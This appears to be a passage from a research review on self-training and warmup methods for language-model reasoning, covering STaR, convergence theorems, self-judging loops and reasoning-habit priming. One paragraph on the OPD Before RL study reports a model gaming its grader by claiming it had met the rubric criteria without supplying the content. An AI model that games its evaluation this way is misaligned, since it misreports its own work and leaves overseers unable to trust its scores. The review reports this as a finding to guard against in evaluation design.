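It is not settled whether training or evaluation contributes more noise. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) sorted problems by difficulty and found that re-evaluating one fixed model reproduced 74–81% of the apparent disagreement between separately trained models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one recipe with only the seed changed and found that variation between training runs was about twice the usual sampling error. Which source is larger probably depends on the measure, since sorting problems into categories exaggerates small changes near a boundary. Repeating the evaluation takes less compute than repeating the training, but it doesn't measure how much a second training run would differ.

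### What survived the controls

Self-training destroyed some abilities. On the 1,163-problem test, STaR lost 106 problems and majority-vote training lost 88, while the untrained model typically lost 8 over the same number of checkpoints. A simpler control with only two evaluations gave 5, which would have made the self-training losses look more unusual than they were. More than half of the losses in each run involved a larger drop in solve rate than any change in the untrained model.

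This damage doesn't show in average accuracy, which rose from 55.0% to 60.6% with STaR. The model learned 149 problems but lost 106, about 15% of those it could solve at the start.

The other result that survived is that distillation significantly improved accuracy on 8 to 11 of the 22 AIME problems that the untrained model solved at most 5 times in 1,408 attempts, depending on the seed. Three forms of self-training, including one that used reinforcement learning, improved accuracy on at most two. The distilled and self-trained models learned from the same stream of problems, and the supervised runs used similar numbers of examples. Distillation also produced a larger overall gain, but a further analysis showed that this doesn't fully explain the difference.

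The evidence is weaker for the ten problems the model had never solved. Across all seeds, distillation improved five of them and self-training improved two, a difference that could be due to chance. The study also covers only three rounds and one family of models.

These results may matter for warmups because many warmups are a form of distillation. The distilled model trained on about 740 examples over its three rounds, fewer than the roughly 1,000 in START's warmup. A warmup from a stronger model might therefore supply solutions that later rounds would rarely find, while a warmup from the model's own outputs might only produce gains earlier that the rounds would have made anyway. *Phantom Gains* did not test this.

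### Designing a fair warmup comparison

A fair comparison needs more than one run with a warmup and one without. The following set separates the main explanations for a difference.

| Run | Before round one | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Real warmup | Training on the warmup data | The full effect |
| Extra training | The same amount of ordinary self-training | Whether a warmup is better than more of the loop |
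| Placebo warmup | Training on data of the same length and format, without the useful content | Whether the content matters |
| Frozen copy | No training, then or later | How much scores move by themselves |

The three trained runs should have equal totals of training steps, generated samples and data, counting the warmup. *SPEAR* (2026) held data constant by dividing a mathematics dataset between supervised warmup and reinforcement learning, and it tested different splits. The final model was best when about 30% of the data was used for warmup, and it got gradually worse with larger shares. Because examples used for warmup were unavailable for reinforcement learning, the benefit could not come from extra problems.

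A placebo is necessary because almost any additional training can change a model. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) added a text-prediction task to an agent's reinforcement learning, intended to teach it useful content. The agent's score rose from 49.5% to 69.3%. Extra passes over the existing data gave 48.9%, so more computation was not the cause. But predicting random words gave 61.5%, and meaningless or shuffled content in the right format gave 73.4% to 76.0%, so the improvement did not come from the useful content. The task was added during reinforcement learning rather than as a warmup, but later experiments with placeholder text apply the same idea to a warmup.

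Each trained run needs several seeds. *Phantom Gains* recommends at least three, all scored on the same problems. Estimating the noise took more repetition. Estimates of the 5.8% false-gain rate ranged from 2.2% to 9.8% with four evaluations of the untrained model, and came within 2 points only with nine. These repeated evaluations can require almost no extra compute, because every run in a study starts from the same untrained model and has to include an evaluation of it anyway.

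The questions used for scoring must not appear in the warmup or the rounds. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, the warmup on an expert's solutions would have looked successful if judged by training reward alone.

Testing on new questions is not enough if the model has learned to fool the grader. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on science questions, with another model grading each answer against a list of criteria. After a supervised warmup and reinforcement learning, the model often wrote that it had met the criteria without supplying the required content. It scored 0.830, while a model given a different warmup scored 0.894. The researchers then regraded the suspicious answers, instructing the grader to ignore such claims. The scores became 0.404 and 0.889, which widened the gap between the warmups from 0.064 to 0.485.

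### Measuring pass@1 and pass@k at every round

Researchers can calculate pass@k from the same samples they use to measure pass@1. If n samples contain c correct ones, the chance that a random group of k samples contains at least one correct answer is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With two correct answers in eight samples, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%. Averaging this over all questions gives the model's score.

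The two measures can move in opposite directions. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), each round raised the model's performance at its normal sampling budget, but in every training run the original model overtook the trained one when both had enough attempts. Pass@1 can therefore rise while the model loses some of the variety that later rounds need.

Pass@k also predicts how useful a warmup will be better than pass@1 does. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, gave models different supervised warmups and then the same reinforcement learning. For one Llama model, accuracy right after the warmup explained only 43% of the variation in final accuracy. When they compared warmup datasets on two models, pass@64 had rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.98 with the final results, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for pass@1.

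Wang and colleagues found a similar mismatch on health questions, where the warmup with the higher immediate score led to the lower score after reinforcement learning. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.527 after a supervised warmup and 0.495 after a warmup in which a larger model guided the smaller model's own answers word by word. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 0.612 with the supervised warmup, 0.632 with the guided one, and 0.567 with no warmup.

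### When to stop the comparison

The runs need to continue until both curves flatten. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a training curve with the formula

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R(C) is the pass rate after an amount of computation C, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling that the run approaches. C_mid is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. A warmup that only gives a head start raises R₀ or lowers C_mid, while one that gives a lasting gain raises A.

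Khatri and colleagues fitted these curves to pass rates on 1,000 held-out problems, measured every 100 training steps. Some methods that were ahead at low compute had lower ceilings. Three repeats of the same recipe gave an error margin of about 0.02 on the fitted ceiling, A, so smaller differences mean little. The curve can only rise towards its ceiling, so it cannot predict a collapse.

### Three patterns behind the same early lead

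Each cell in the invented example below gives two pass@1 scores on held-out questions. The first is from the run with a warmup, and the second is from the run without one. The warmed-up run is the same in every row.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 6 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head start that fades | 50 / 30 | 57 / 44 | 64 / 60 | 65 / 65 | 65 / 65 |
| Lasting gain | 50 / 30 | 57 / 40 | 64 / 50 | 65 / 53 | 65 / 53 |
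| Collapse avoided | 50 / 30 | 57 / 44 | 64 / 60 | 65 / 31 | 65 / 8 |

After round one, the warmup shows a 20-point benefit in all three cases. After four rounds, the second case appears different, but the results for the fading head start and the avoided collapse are still identical. If the warmup takes as much training as one round, the fair comparison in the top row is between 50 after the warmup and one round and 44 after two rounds without the warmup, a lead of only 6 points.

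A warmup's head start sometimes fades with further training. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that large gaps between differently fine-tuned models became much smaller with more reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues found that Qwen3 models finished at about the same level even when more warmup data had substantially improved their starting scores. A head start can still reduce the amount of reinforcement learning needed. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, a model warmed up on written critiques reached the no-warmup run's best held-out score after about 60 of 300 reinforcement learning steps.

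An early lead from warmup can also reverse. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), supervised warmup at first raised the accuracy of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model but lowered the maximum it reached during reinforcement learning, and 500 warmup steps did more harm than 100. In Wang and colleagues' results on health questions, the same Llama model finished at 0.602 without a warmup, 0.526 after the supervised warmup and 0.634 after the guided one. Confirming that the 3-point gain lasts would take repeated runs.

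*InftyThink+* (2026), which trains models to reason at great length, may be an example of a warmup preventing collapse. The paper compared reinforcement learning with and without a warmup under otherwise identical settings and concluded that the warmup was critical for stability. With the warmup, the reward rose steadily and scores on three benchmarks improved with few or no setbacks.

One pair of runs is weak evidence for this pattern, because the timing of a collapse can vary by chance. *Phantom Gains* includes a reinforcement learning method, rewarded by majority vote, that collapsed into endless repetition on AIME with all three seeds. The collapse came after one, two or three rounds, even though the training problems and their order were the same each time. If the longest-lasting run had been the only one with a warmup, the warmup would have looked like the reason it lasted longer.

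In the run that broke down, test accuracy rose from 18.3% to 29.5% after the first round, then fell to 9.0% after the second. Stopping after one round would therefore have shown an 11-point gain and missed the collapse. The accuracy of the training signal, a majority vote on the training problems, didn't reveal the collapse either, since it rose from 77.9% to 85.1% as test accuracy fell. The share of test answers cut off by the length limit did reveal the problem, at 47% after the first round and 96% after the second.

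## STaR and the minimum ability a loop needs to start

START's run without a warmup got going from a pass rate of 3.24%, so a loop can start with a weak model, but some models are too weak. STaR, one of the earliest self-training loops for reasoning, gives a first indication of the limit because it has no warmup phase. Zelikman and colleagues instead put a few worked examples in the prompt, which was enough to start the loop with one model but not with another.

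### Worked examples in place of a warmup

STaR needs a large set of questions with known answers. It also needs about ten examples that include a rationale, which is the written reasoning that leads to the answer. Each round has four steps:

1. The current model reads the worked examples and a new question, then writes a rationale and an answer.
2. A filter keeps the rationale if the answer matches the known one.
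3. If the answer was wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. The filter keeps the new rationale if it ends in the right answer.
4. The developers fine-tune the original model on everything the filter kept, and the result becomes the current model for the next round.

The loop repeats until accuracy levels off.

The worked examples do part of a warmup's job, since they show the model what a good answer looks like and make an acceptable one more likely in round one. Unlike a warmup, they don't change the weights, and they stay in the prompt in later rounds, so later training can't overwrite them. Zelikman and colleagues found that keeping them in the prompt greatly reduced drift, in which the rationales grow less like the original examples over time. Including them during fine-tuning also raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions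 about everyday knowledge, from 60.9% to 68.8% without hints and from 69.9% to 72.5% with hints.

The first round, which has the weakest data, is also the shortest. It lasts 40 training steps by default, and each later round is 20% longer. Zelikman and colleagues report that training slowly at the beginning led to better final models.

### Reasoning backwards from the answer

Zelikman and colleagues call the third step rationalisation. Without it, questions the model keeps getting wrong add no training data, and the model stops improving once it solves no new questions.

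One example in STaR asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. With "grocery cart" marked as correct, the model only has to explain why a cart fits better than a mouth or a fruit market. The training example leaves out the hint, as if the model had found the answer unaided. ReToolSQL's warmup uses the same method once, before reinforcement learning, while STaR uses it in every round.

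Hints helped a lot on CommonsenseQA but hardly at all on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. On CommonsenseQA, they raised the share of questions that supplied training data from 69.7% to 86.7%, and accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, hints supplied data for only 0.5% of the questions, and accuracy went from 10.1% to 10.7%. A likely reason is that the final number in a word problem reveals little about the steps that lead to it.

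Drawing more varied samples is another way to get answers to hard questions, but it made STaR worse. When Zelikman and colleagues raised the temperature, which makes sampling more random, the model reached more correct answers through incorrect reasoning. On arithmetic, its written working became meaningless and it stopped improving. Extra sampling can therefore replace a warmup only if the additional accepted answers are worth training on.

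### From under 1% to 89.5%

The arithmetic task was to add two numbers of up to five digits, writing out each column and carry. The model was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. With worked examples in the prompt, it got less than 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. After one round with rationalisation, it got 32% of the two-digit sums right. After 16 rounds, its overall accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 examples to give the answer directly.

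One-digit sums probably made this start possible. Without hints, the model improved in stages, doing poorly on sums of each length until it did well on sums one digit shorter. A loop can apparently start from a very low average score if some of its questions are easy enough. Prakash and Buvanesh likewise got a stalled run to improve by adding easier problems.

GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start the loop even on arithmetic. Zelikman and colleagues conclude that the initial model must perform above chance when prompted with worked examples. They give no accuracy figures for GPT-2, so the result doesn't show where the threshold is. They also did not try giving GPT-2 a warmup.

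When guesses are often correct, a model's attempts can pass the filter without good reasoning. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 10% of its attempts, always answers those correctly, and guesses on the rest.

| Possible answers | Share of attempts accepted | Share of accepted attempts with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 18% |
| 5 | 28% | 36% |
| 100 | 11% | 92% |

The yes-or-no task has the highest pass rate but produces the worst training data. Zelikman and colleagues list this as a limitation of STaR and leave open how to filter out bad reasoning in such tasks. The problem also affects CommonsenseQA, where random guessing is right about 20% of the time and choosing by simple word associations is right about 30% of the time.

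### A proof that beating chance can be enough

Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *RL-STaR*, turned the "above chance" requirement into a theorem. They model reasoning as a chain of N steps, each with M possible results, only one of which is correct. A number δ describes the model's ability at each step. The probability of taking the correct step is

(1 + (M−1)δ) / M,

so δ = 0 means random guessing, and δ approaches 1 as the model becomes perfect. Each round generates many chains, keeps those with the right final answer, and sets the model's step probabilities to match the kept chains.

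The loop improves every round and converges to perfect reasoning if δ is above zero at every step, or at all but one step where it is zero. If δ is zero at two or more steps, nothing changes, however many rounds follow.

The table applies their formula to three-step chains with 64 possible results per step. Each cell gives the share of chains with the right final answer, which is 1.6% for pure guessing.

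| Starting ability | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.2 at every step | 2.4% | 13.1% | 86.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| δ = 0.1 at every step | 1.7% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 62.7% | 99.7% |
| One step at chance, the others at 0.2 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 23.0% | 95.0% |
| Two steps at chance, the other at 0.2 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

In this model, a warmup that raised δ from 0.1 to 0.2 at every step would only save about a round. But if two steps were at chance level, a warmup that taught the model a little about one of them would let the loop succeed instead of failing permanently. These two outcomes are hard to distinguish from early scores, since the third row is only 0.1 points ahead of the fourth after one round.

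The loop can repair a single chance-level step when the model tends to get the steps before and after it right, because chains that end correctly are then more likely to have that step right too. With two chance-level steps, a wrong result at one is just as likely as a correct result to lead to the right answer, so filtering by the answer favours neither.

The third row also shows that a model can start the loop when its final answers are no better than guesses. The minimum requirement is slightly weaker than the one Zelikman and colleagues give, because it depends on the model's ability at the individual steps.

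At first, most of the accepted chains can contain a wrong step. With δ = 0.1, about 91% of the chains that reach the right answer do. The loop still improves because the mistakes at each step are spread over 63 wrong results, while the correct steps all reinforce the one right result.

The proof depends on several simplifications:

- Training reproduces the step frequencies in the kept chains exactly.
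- The number of samples is effectively unlimited.
- Every chain has the same number of steps, and every step has the same number of possible results.
- At each step, all the wrong results are equally likely.
- Each step depends only on the result of the step before it.
- The loop doesn't use rationalisation.

Assuming plentiful samples removes the shortage of correct chains that most warmups address. With the values in the second row, a loop that drew eight samples for each of 64 questions would accept only eight or nine chains in its first round, and on average fewer than one would be correct throughout. The bound from Liu and colleagues counts samples, so it covers this shortage better than the result from Chang and colleagues, which shows whether the loop improves or gets worse when data is plentiful.

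The assumption that each step depends only on the previous one also matters, because real language models can read the whole chain. Chang and colleagues give an example in which a model that also sees the original question learns to reach the right answer after a wrong middle step. Such chains then stay in the training data forever.

In their experiments, the researchers reset the weights of GPT-2 and other small models, then trained them on deliberately noisy chains that matched a chosen δ. In one task, the model interleaved two three-digit binary strings, with 64 possible results per step. At δ = 0.1, only about 11% of the steps in the noisy chains were correct, yet accuracy rose over the rounds faster than the theory predicts. The models learned to produce the most common steps more often than those steps appeared in the data, which sped up convergence.

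The noisy training worked much like a warmup, which suggests that warmup data can be mostly wrong if its errors are scattered. The same warmup might not have been enough for GPT-2 to succeed with STaR, because these tasks were simpler and the researchers restricted the models to valid results.

As the theory predicts, GPT-2 failed to reach near-perfect accuracy when two steps started at chance. But it improved at the remaining steps, where the theory predicts no change.

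### Retraining without a filter

The RL-STaR proof relies on known answers to remove bad chains. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, studied what happens without any filter. In their loop, a model generates examples, trains on a mixture of those and a fixed set of real examples, and repeats. They proved that the loop is stable if

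λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

and the first model is close enough to the best one available. The symbols mean the following:

- λ is the number of generated examples for each real one in the mixture.
- ε is the distance between the real data and the best model that the architecture can represent. It is not the error of the first model.
- α measures how sharply the fit to the real data worsens as the weights move away from their best values.
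- L limits how much this sharpness can vary from one example to another similar one.

With invented values of ε = 0.1, L = 2 and α = 1, and one generated example for every four real ones (λ = 0.25), the left side is 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3, which is below 1/2. The theorem also limits the share of the error that remains after each round, here to about 0.3/(1 − 0.3), or 43%. After three rounds, at most about 8% of the first model's distance from the best weights would remain. With λ = 0.6, the left side is 0.72, so the guarantee no longer applies.

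The term in brackets is never below 1, so λ must be under 1/2 even for an ideal architecture. The guarantee therefore requires more than two real examples for every generated one.

Even when the first model is good, small sampling errors accumulate if nothing corrects them. Suppose the model is a bell curve that fits the real data perfectly at the start, and each round fits a new curve to ten samples from the current one. On average, the new curve is about 2.7% narrower than the old one, since ten samples tend to miss the extremes. After 100 rounds, its expected width is about 6% of the original. Bertrand and colleagues prove that this collapse happens from any starting curve, and that larger samples only slow it down. Including real data in every round counteracts this narrowing.

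The experiments used image generators. Every model that trained only on its own images deteriorated. One model stayed stable on a set of small photographs with equal amounts of real and generated data (λ = 1), which is outside the guarantee. On a set of faces, the same type of model was stable only with λ below about 0.5. The guarantee's condition is therefore sufficient for stability but not always necessary.

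A warmup changes where a loop starts, but it doesn't change λ unless the warmup examples stay in the training data. Mixing them into every round might therefore protect a loop better than using them once. STaR doesn't fit the theorem neatly because the model writes almost all its rationales, yet the known answers add outside information every round.

An earlier theorem suggests that the starting point can also limit the final result. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Improve Generalization in Self-Training?*, analysed a small network that predicts numbers. In each round it trains on a fixed labelled set and on its own pseudo-labels for other data, with no filter. If its initial weights W₀ are close enough to the true weights W*, the loop approaches

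λ̂W* + (1 − λ̂)W₀,

where λ̂ depends on how heavily training weights the labelled data. It can be at most √(N/N*), where N is the number of labels and N* is the number that would be enough without self-training. With 64% of the necessary labels, λ̂ is at most 0.8, so the loop's target keeps at least 20% of the initial error.

A better starting point therefore leads to a better final result in this network. In Chang and colleagues' model, every starting point that lets the loop improve leads to the same final result, and a better one only reduces the number of rounds needed. The most important difference is probably that unfiltered pseudo-labels carry the first model's errors into later rounds, whereas checking against known answers removes many of them. Neither result is about a full-sized language model, so they are better evidence of how the starting point affects the result than of how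 large the effect is.

### When the model checks its own answers

Many loops fall between these extremes, with a filter that is useful but makes mistakes. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tested one such loop, SimpleSE, on logic puzzles in which the model must work out which people always tell the truth and which always lie.

In SimpleSE, the model writes eight solutions to each puzzle, then judges each solution 16 times. A solution is labelled good if a large enough share of its judgements are "correct", and bad if a large enough share are "incorrect". The loop discards the rest and runs preference optimisation on pairs of good and bad solutions. For comparison, the researchers ran the same training but checked solutions against known answers. Training used puzzles with two or three people, and the tests used two to eight.

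| Model | Before training | After one round, own check | After one round, known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 30.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 53.6% |

The smallest model gained almost nothing from checking its own work. It reached 8.4% with the best of four settings for how strongly its judgements had to agree, and with the other three its accuracy fell to between 5.6% and 6.5%. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs about 30% accuracy on these puzzles before its own judgements do more good than harm.

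That figure is only a rough guide. The researchers tested no Gemma model scoring between 7.8% and 31.0%, so the threshold for that family could be anywhere in that range. Qwen started at 17.3% and still gained about two points. The 30% figure also can't be a general minimum for learning, because the smallest model improved by 4.7 points when known answers replaced its own judgements. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned from checkable rewards without a warmup, also started from a low score.

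### Why the threshold depends on the check

The effect of the check can be worked out from two error rates. Let p be the model's accuracy, s the share of correct answers that the check accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Out of all the model's answers, the check accepts a share ps that are right and (1−p)f that are wrong. Most of the accepted answers are right when

p > f / (s + f).

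Qi and colleagues measured s and f for two of their models on 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions. The last column gives the formula's result.

| Check | Correct answers accepted (s) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | Accuracy needed for a correct majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal check | 100% | 0% | Anything above 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B after one round | 62% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 1B after one round | 36% | 22% | 38% |
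| Gemma 3 4B before training | 52% | 42% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 1B before training | 32% | 30% | 48% |

On test puzzles of the size used for training, the 4B model started at 62.0% accuracy, above its 45% requirement. At these rates, about 67% of the solutions it accepted would be right. The 1B model started at 20.9%, far below its requirement, and about 22% of its accepted solutions would be right. A warmup could help a loop like the 1B model's either by raising the model's accuracy or by making it a better judge.

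A correct majority is a convenient dividing line rather than a strict minimum, and preference optimisation moves the line. SimpleSE compares solutions to the same puzzle. For each pair in the wrong order, it produces about

s(1−f) / (f(1−s))

pairs in the right order, and p cancels out. This ratio is about 1.5 for the untrained 4B model and 1.1 for the 1B model. Low accuracy therefore makes useful pairs rarer without making them less reliable, but a judge that can barely tell right from wrong produces almost as many harmful pairs as helpful ones. These estimates are rough, since the 1B model accepted 16 correct solutions and 15 wrong ones, a difference of one.

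Judging ability also varies with the task and the prompt. The 4B model's individual judgements agreed with those of a stronger model, which had the answers, 81–89% of the time on competition mathematics but only 53–60% of the time on the logic puzzles. A 27-billion-parameter model's agreement on the puzzles ranged from 68% to 90%, depending on how the prompt described the judging task. Rewriting the prompt might therefore lower a threshold for starting the loop, without any training.

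A version of the loop in which the model also criticises and revises its solutions widened the gap between small and large models. The 12B model reached 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it achieved with known answers, while the 1B model stayed at 7.8%. Revision helps only if it fixes more solutions than it breaks. In a sample of 100 solutions from the 4B model, one round of revision fixed 27 wrong solutions and broke 12 right ones. For the 1B model, the two numbers were nearly equal.

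### Reliable labels before or after self-training

Developers who have known answers for only part of their data could use those answers first, as a warmup, or save them for later. Qi and colleagues tested both orders on the 4B model. Round one used puzzles with two or three people, and round two used puzzles with four or five.

| Check in round one | Check in round two | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
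| Own | Own | 44.8% |
| Known answers | Own | 48.0% |
| Own | Known answers | 53.3% |
| Known answers | Known answers | 53.3% |

Using known answers only in the first round gave a 3.2-point advantage over using none. Using them in the second round gave an 8.5-point advantage, whether or not the first round had also used them. This model could already start the loop by itself, and the reliable check that known answers provide helped it more in the second round.

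Having known answers for harder puzzles may explain part of the advantage, but it can't explain all of it, because a round with the model's own check followed by one with known answers reached 53.2% when both used only the easier puzzles. Scores varied by about two points between repeated evaluations, so the 3.2-point gain from the early labels is less certain than the 8.5-point gain from the later ones. The order might also matter differently for a model like the 1B one, whose own first round achieved almost nothing.

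More rounds with the model's own check did not close the gap. On the easier puzzles, the 4B model's score rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, 43.3% and 44.1% over three rounds, while its pass@32 rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. The loop made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but hardly increased the number of puzzles it could solve in 32 attempts.

### Giving a judge its start

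A loop can also train the judge, which then needs a minimum ability of its own. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, trained reward models to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Their method, SER, starts with a warmup on 15% of the human-labelled comparisons. The reward model then labels the remaining comparisons itself, trains on the labels it is most confident about, and repeats.

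Their convergence argument assumes that the judge starts with more than 50% accuracy and that its confident labels are also right more than half the time. Fifty percent is chance level for a choice between two options. Below it, most of the judge's labels would be wrong, and training on them would reinforce the errors.

These two conditions do not guarantee improvement. For example, a judge could be right 70% of the time overall but only 55% of the time on the labels it keeps. It would meet both conditions, but training on those labels could easily make it worse. Huang, Fan and colleagues acknowledge that SER still needs a rigorous theoretical analysis.

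SER worked well when the judge started only slightly above 50%. On a dataset of conversations with an assistant, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters scored 56.0% after the warmup and 68.1% after self-training, about the same as the 68.0% it reached with all the human labels. Across four datasets and three models, scores after the warmup ranged from 55.8% to 69.0%, and self-training improved all of them. No judge started below 50%, so the experiments don't test whether the loop would fail there.

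The first round of SER added 4.5 points of accuracy on average. The second round added the least and lowered accuracy for one model. SER then switched to harder comparisons between responses of similar quality, and accuracy rose again.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* uses one model to both write and judge responses, and its seed data includes examples of judging as well as examples of good answers. A warmup with only good answers could improve the responses but leave the model too unreliable as a judge to choose between them.

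A larger warmup also raised SER's final accuracy. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the conversation data, accuracy after self-training was 68.6% with a warmup on 15% of the human labels and 71.8% with a warmup on 60%. Training on all the human labels without self-training gave 70.5%. Replacing the 15% of human labels with labels from GPT-4o gave 67.6% after self-training, so the warmup labels did not have to come from people.

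## Priming with reasoning habits before reinforcement learning

Two models can start training with similar scores and improve by very different amounts. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used identical reinforcement learning to train two open models with about 3 billion parameters each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the same number game. Both began with similarly low accuracy, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

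Both models had about equally few correct answers, so a shortage of them, the usual explanation for START's slow start without a warmup, does not explain this gap. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the gap to reasoning habits that Qwen already had and Llama lacked. They tested this by priming Llama, which means giving it a short warmup on examples of those habits.

### One puzzle and four habits

In Countdown, the player combines a few given numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing to reach a target. One puzzle gives 25, 30, 3 and 4, with a target of 32. The solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. An invented attempt at this puzzle shows the four habits:

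- *Verification* means checking a result. The model tries 30 + 25 − 3 × 4, gets 43, and notes that 43 is not 32.
- *Backtracking* means abandoning an approach that has failed. The model gives up on adding 25 and goes back to the original numbers.
- *Backward chaining* means working back from the goal. Since 32 is 8 × 4, the other three numbers need to make 8.
- *Subgoal setting* means breaking the problem into smaller ones. The model sets out to make 8 and finds 30 − 25 + 3.

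With these habits, a model can search among possible solutions instead of writing one straight through. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to count how often each habit appeared in the answers. Before training, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. Llama-3.1-70B, a far larger model, showed them more often than the small Llama but still rarely backtracked.

Training used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a relative of GRPO in which a second network estimates the expected reward. Each model made four attempts at each puzzle. A correct answer earned 1 point, and the right format earned another 0.1. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it began to verify and backtrack more. Llama did little of either throughout the run.

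Later in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried combinations until one worked. A count of the reasoning habits that appear in the model's output can therefore fall while the model is still searching for a solution.

### The priming data and its controls

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, wrote the priming examples. One dataset showed only backtracking, three paired backtracking with one of the other habits, and one showed all four. Claude's instructions were to use only the listed habits. It did not always solve the puzzle, but it reliably showed the habits. Each dataset had 1,000 training examples, and the models trained on them five times before reinforcement learning.

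Priming with backtracking, alone or combined with other habits, led to large gains for both models. Llama matched Qwen's results or exceeded them.

Two control datasets tested whether any warmup, or any longer answer, would have had the same effect. One left the reasoning empty, and the other filled it with placeholder text as long as the examples with all four habits. After either control, Llama reached only about 30–35%, roughly its score with no warmup. Qwen also did worse after warmup on the empty reasoning, and it stopped using the habits it already had.

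Another dataset contained all four habits but only wrong answers. Llama did as well after this warmup as after one with correct answers. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the habits in the warmup data matter more than the correctness of its answers.

During reinforcement learning, the model primed with all four habits used backtracking and verification more often, but backward chaining and subgoal setting less. Each of these last two habits persisted when the warmup had paired it only with backtracking. A model may drop a habit when another serves the same purpose better, but the experiment does not show why the two habits declined.

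### Changing the pretraining text instead

Examples from one game might teach habits that work only in that game, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried to teach the habits through general mathematical text. They used Qwen-2.5-32B to look for the four habits in 200,000 documents from two large collections of mathematical web pages, and found that backtracking and verification were rare.

The researchers built two sets of documents from OpenWebMath, one of the collections. One set was rich in the habits, and the other, a control, had almost none. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote both sets as questions followed by written reasoning and an answer, and each set contained 8.3 million tokens. Llama matched Qwen's progress on Countdown after further pretraining on the rich set, but improved only a little after pretraining on the control set.

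The rewriting may have exaggerated the difference between the sets, because the researchers prompted the rewriting model to include the habits in the rich set but gave it no such instruction for the control. But the two sets had the same format, length and rewriting model, so the habits are still the most likely reason for the different results.

### Why a wrong answer can still teach something

A failed Countdown attempt can contain plenty of correct work. In the invented attempt above, the model correctly calculated that 30 + 25 − 3 × 4 is 43 and was right to reject it. Even if the attempt had ended with a wrong answer, it would still have shown how to test a combination and move on.

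Countdown answers can be checked exactly, so during reinforcement learning, copying Claude's mistakes earns only the format bonus, while checking and trying again leads to more rewards. The warmup can therefore teach these habits and leave correctness to later training. This would probably work less well if a majority vote replaced the exact check, since a vote can reward shared mistakes.

Gandhi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviour that already appears in successful answers. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites several studies with similar conclusions, including evidence that base models already backtrack and verify. However, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) found a case where training did more than amplify complete solutions. On the hardest problems in an artificial grammar, the starting model found no solution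 in 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. The starting model could already do some of the steps, and training combined them into longer procedures. A warmup might therefore need to supply only the parts of a useful behaviour.

Instructions given during reinforcement learning can also influence which habits develop, as fine-tuning can. In *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) changed only the instructions shown to Qwen2.5-7B during reinforcement learning and the matching format reward. Asking for a plan, code or relevant knowledge produced models with different styles of reasoning. Their average accuracy ranged from 44.0% to 46.6%, up from 40.6% before training.

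### Warmups without a stronger teacher

The Countdown experiments used two small models and one game, and the warmup was partly distillation because Claude wrote the examples. Llama later improved by learning from its own attempts, but the habits that made this possible came from the warmup. Later researchers have used several warmup methods that do not rely on a stronger teacher.

In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on each of eight puzzle tasks. They collected the trained models' answers to new problems, used them to warm up fresh copies of the original model, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Warming up on correct answers gave better scores than reinforcement learning alone on nearly every task. Warming up on wrong answers changed scores in the same direction as warming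 up on correct ones, with one exception, so it also helped on some tasks.

This method could not build a correct warmup for Sudoku because the trained model produced no correct solutions. Its reward had stayed at 0.1, the value of the format bonus.

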